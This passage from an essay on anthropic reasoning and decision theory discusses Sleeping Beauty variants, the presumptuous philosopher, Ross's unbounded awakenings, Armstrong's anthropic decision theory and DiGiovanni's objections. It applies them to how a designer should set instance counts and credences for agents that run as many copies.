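The agent also has to average the count over runs, using the probabilities assigned before the run begins. If a causal thirder wakes up and estimates the number of instances given Tails, she finds a thousand about 91 per cent likely and expects about 910. If she used 910 as the count, she would weight by the number of instances twice and pay no more than 0.11 cents for the ticket. A designer who estimates the average size of a run by surveying running instances makes the same mistake, because most instances belong to large runs.

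An average is a poor guide for an agent that can go broke before the rare run with a thousand instances arrives. Abramowitz's growth-seeking bettor would stake 83 per cent of her wealth on Tails at every awakening here. There is a 90 per cent chance that none of the first twenty runs has a thousand instances. If none does, and ten land Heads and ten Tails, she would have less than a hundred-thousandth of her money left.

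### The Presumptuous Philosopher

Nick Bostrom used a larger version of this effect to argue against thirder-style belief. As Armstrong tells it, the universe contains either a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion, and physics favours neither. Some physicists are about to run an experiment to find out which is true. A presumptuous philosopher tells them he is almost certainly in the larger universe because it has so many more observers, and he will bet on this at a trillion trillion to one. If the experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of error and favours the smaller universe, his odds fall only to a million trillion to one.

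Armstrong points out that the argument depends on the number of philosophers in this position, not on the number of observers. If each universe contains exactly one such philosopher, the thirder considers the two universes equally likely, because he is more likely to exist in the larger one but less likely to be the philosopher there, and the two effects cancel. So the example needs something like one such philosopher in the smaller universe and a trillion trillion in the larger.

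Changing the pairing doesn't remove the extreme bet. An evidential double-halfer who wants to maximise the philosophers' total winnings gives each universe a probability of 1/2 and still bets at a trillion trillion to one, because a trillion trillion others bet with him in the larger universe. Armstrong finds this no stranger than any other case of maximising expected utility with huge stakes and tiny probabilities. That seems right about the bet, but a thirder's credence can still mislead people. If asked how likely a thousand-instance run is, a causal thirder will say 83 per cent, though only one run in 200 has a thousand instances.

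### When the number of awakenings has no limit

Jacob Ross described a case in which Beauty wakes 2ⁿ times with probability 1/2ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected number of awakenings, so the total is infinite. A thirder's credence in each value of n is proportional to its probability times its number of awakenings, and this product is always 1. She would therefore need equal credences in infinitely many values of n, which cannot add up to 1.

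*To sleep, perchance to have indiscriminable collocated awakenings*, a reply to Ross, argues that halfers face a problem here too. Suppose Beauty must serve a sentence of unpleasant awakenings with one of two groups of researchers. Each group has already drawn its number of awakenings in Ross's way, so the expected number is infinite. She picks the first group. A judge offers to halve her sentence if she switches to the second, and she accepts because the groups are alike. The first group then reveals its number, and the judge lets her return if she serves twice that number. She prefers any finite sentence to an infinite expected one, so she returns and serves twice what she would have served had she stayed.

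The reply also notes that nobody could carry out Ross's experiment in our world. Real systems have a limit on the number of instances, but where a designer sets it can matter a great deal. In Ross's case, raising the limit from about a million awakenings to about a trillion raises the average from 21 to 41. In *The Ultimate Sleeping Beauty Problem*, researchers toss a coin until it lands heads, then wake Beauty 3ⁿ times, where n is the number of tosses. With a limit of 3²⁰ awakenings, the average is about 13,300, and each further toss they allow multiplies it by about 1.5, so the average depends more on the limit than on the coin.

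The two pairings give different results when losses are limited. Suppose Tails creates instances as in Ross's case, each instance can take the usual bet, and the operator stops collecting once a run has lost $100. If every instance accepts, the average loss on Tails is $7.56, so an evidential double-halfer correctly accepts when x is above 7.56. The causal thirder's formula gives no answer, because it divides by the expected number of instances, which is infinite even with the limit on losses.

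### When only a range is known

Sometimes a designer can say only that the average count on Tails lies between a and b. Let m be the figure that the agent uses and n the true average. As with any miscount on the usual bet, the agent can lose up to |m − n|/2 per run. Since n may be as low as a or as high as b, its largest possible loss is half of m − a or half of b − m, whichever is greater. Raising m increases the first and reduces the second, so the greater of the two is smallest when they are equal:

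m = (a + b)/2

The agent should use the midpoint of the range from a to b, which limits its loss to (b − a)/4 dollars per run. If the range is 2 to 10, the midpoint is 6 and the agent can lose at most 2 dollars per run. It could lose 4 dollars per run if it used 2 or 10 instead.

The midpoint is also best for the Heads ticket, where the largest loss for a given n is |m − n|/(2(m + 1)). With the same range, an agent that uses 6 pays up to 14.3 cents for the ticket and risks losing about 29 cents per run. It would risk 36 cents if it used 10 and $1.33 if it used 2.

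An agent that can randomise can do better than by relying on any single figure. On the usual bet, it can accept with probability (x − a)/(b − a) when x lies within the range. This halves the largest possible average loss, to 1 dollar in the example. The designer would have to add randomising as a separate rule, because under either pairing the agent considers it worthwhile only when accepting and refusing seem equally good.

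The midpoint is a cautious choice for an agent that knows only the two ends of the range, but even rough probabilities are usually better. In the thousand-instance case, the midpoint between 1 and 1,000 is 500.5, and an agent that used it would pay only 0.2 cents for a ticket worth buying at 8 cents.

The rule also fails for joint payoffs. The driver's road may have one, two or three exits. If she plans for two and there is only one, she earns 2 less than she could have. If she instead continues about 27 per cent of the time, she earns at most 0.82 less than she could have, whichever number is right.

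### From the payoffs to the pairing

Suppose an operator runs one copy of a purchasing agent in quiet hours and several in busy hours. Half of all hours are busy, and no copy can tell which kind of hour it is in. A purchase gains x dollars in a quiet hour and loses 1 dollar in a busy one.

The designer should first establish how the operator settles the purchases. If every purchase goes through, payoffs are separate and the designer needs only the average count. If the operator cancels duplicates, only one purchase per hour takes effect, and the agent should buy whenever x is above 1, however many copies there are. If a second purchase spoils the first, payoffs are joint, and the designer needs a probability for each possible count.

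With separate payoffs, the matching count is the ratio of consequential queries in busy hours to those in quiet hours. If the designer can only narrow the ratio down to between 2 and 10, and so uses 6, every component that needs the count should use 6 too.

The designer should then repeat the calculation with 2 and with 10. At x = 12 the agent buys either way, so a better estimate would not change its decision. At x = 5 it should buy if the count is 2 and decline if it is 10. If these are the only possibilities and are equally likely, finding out which is true is worth an average of 75 cents per hour.

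The designer can choose the pairing last, because when payoffs are separate, both pairings act the same way given the same count. A log of individual decisions is enough for a causal thirder, even if it doesn't show which decisions shared an hour. An evidential double-halfer suits a designer who has records of whole hours and their total earnings, and who can also make sure that the agent links her choice to all the copies that see what she sees and to no others. If another component will read the agent's credence, the designer should choose the thirder's credence when that component acts once per instance and the double-halfer's when it acts once per run.

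Joint payoffs give a stronger reason to prefer one pairing over the other, unless the designer can work out the best policy and install it. An evidential double-halfer doesn't get stuck always leaving at the first exit, but in large problems her policies can be too hard to compute.

### Deciding without self-locating credence

Armstrong proposes leaving out the belief rule. Anthropic decision theory uses only the probabilities an outsider would give to each world, the agent's preferences, and what the agent knows about who decides as it does. When Beauty is offered the coupon that pays 1 pound on Tails, she reasons as she would have on Sunday. She adds up the gains from both Tails awakenings and buys the coupon at any price below two thirds of a pound. She does not ask what day it is or how confident she should now be in Tails.

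Copies created after the toss did not exist on Sunday, so they cannot think back to it. Armstrong covers their case by adding the principle that the origin of a decision problem makes no difference to the right choice. They should therefore choose as if an original Beauty had planned for them.

The theory also covers agents that are not exact copies. A "linking" is a restriction on the decisions that two agents can jointly reach, and it is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both believe it. For identical agents, "we will decide alike" is self-confirming, but "we will decide differently" is not. An agent that follows the theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any other agent that would do the same, and then maximises expected utility assuming that the linking holds.

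In one example, each Beauty has an independent 50 per cent chance of valuing the coupon at 5 pence more than its face value, perhaps because she likes the colour. The two can still count on making the same decision when the price is below two thirds of a pound, or more than 5 pence above it. At prices in between, assuming that they will make the same decision could lead them to make different ones.

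Anthropic decision theory still depends on the count, because Beauty adds up the gains over all the awakenings she believes occur. She therefore loses as much from a miscount as an agent using either pairing.

Selfishness doesn't always remove the need for a count either. Suppose Heads creates one of two women, chosen at random, and Tails creates both. If each cares only about her own body, buying costs her money on Heads only in the half of cases in which she exists. She therefore buys at any price below two thirds of a pound, and with n women the limit is n/(n + 1). But if she regards whichever woman exists on Heads as herself, the limit is half a pound for any n. The designer has to settle what the agent cares about before deciding whether it needs a count.

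### Whether to choose beliefs for the bets they produce

Choosing a pairing for its results means adjusting a credence to get better outcomes. DiGiovanni objects to this in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, because a credence is supposed to reflect how the world is. If Beauty should be a thirder when she chooses causally and a double-halfer when she chooses evidentially, then someone unsure which decision theory to follow would have to adjust her credence about the coin to match her view of rational action. Her credence would also depend on whether she cares about her copies. DiGiovanni knows of no other subject on which beliefs should depend on values in this way, and quotes Joe Carlsmith's complaint about the advice to "believe whatever you have to in order to do the right thing".

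*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* shows how far such adjustment can go. It considers a causal chooser whose twin acts as if the twin had consulted three simulations. To make the best policy acceptable to the chooser, the paper gives her a credence of 6/7 that she is in one of those simulations, even though the twin need not have run any. Apart from this result, the paper's reason is that an agent should perhaps identify with anything that is sure to act as it does. DiGiovanni's objection applies with full force only if that reason fails.

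The more recent *How to not do decision theory backwards* (DiGiovanni 2026) generalizes the objection. It describes a friend who feels strongly that he should play a dice game whose odds he can't work out, and who therefore assigns higher probabilities to the outcomes in which he wins. He uses his wish to play to justify the probabilities, when the probabilities should justify playing. The essay also argues that we can't settle the matter by asking which theory performs best, because the theories disagree about what performing well under uncertainty means.

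One of Conitzer's examples supports the objection. A biased coin lands Heads 99 per cent of the time. Beauty wakes three times however it lands, and presses Left or Right each time. On Heads, she gets 200 dollars if she never presses Right, 300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and 100 if she presses it every time. On Tails, she gets 100 dollars for each Left. She assumes that her choices at the other two awakenings match each other. On Heads, pressing Right then earns her 100 dollars more than pressing Left, whichever button she presses at the other two. A causal chooser with the correct credence therefore always presses Right and earns an average of 99 dollars. She would always press Left and average 201 dollars if she were 99 per cent sure of Tails, but that credence is clearly wrong. An evidential chooser with the correct credence also always presses Left and averages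 201 dollars.

The objection is persuasive about what to believe, but a designer can accept it in full. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz distinguishes the rational choice in a situation from the decision rule an engineer should build into an agent so that it earns the most over its lifetime. He thinks it would be insane to ruin yourself by refusing a blackmailer who wants a single dollar, even if people known to refuse are rarely blackmailed. Yet an engineer could sensibly build an agent that refuses. Schwarz himself would prefer to leave the choice rule causal and change what the agent values, for example by giving it enough pride to resist blackmail.

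A designer could treat Beauty's bet in the same way. A causal halfer who values each dollar on Tails as if it were n dollars bets as a causal thirder does, while keeping her credence in Heads at 1/2. She still needs the right count, because it now determines how much she values money on Tails.

The advance commitments DiGiovanni accepts also leave an agent's beliefs unchanged. In the comments on the 2024 essay, a commenter argues that agents able to rewrite themselves would commit early, so hardly any would still act on the updates DiGiovanni defends. DiGiovanni replies that those agents had predecessors who bound them, and that someone without such a predecessor has no reason to act as they do. An agent's designer is something like a predecessor, and for the designer, performing well means following the best advance policy.

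The designer can therefore store the thirder's 83 per cent as a weight for betting and keep a separate estimate of how often a thousand instances run.
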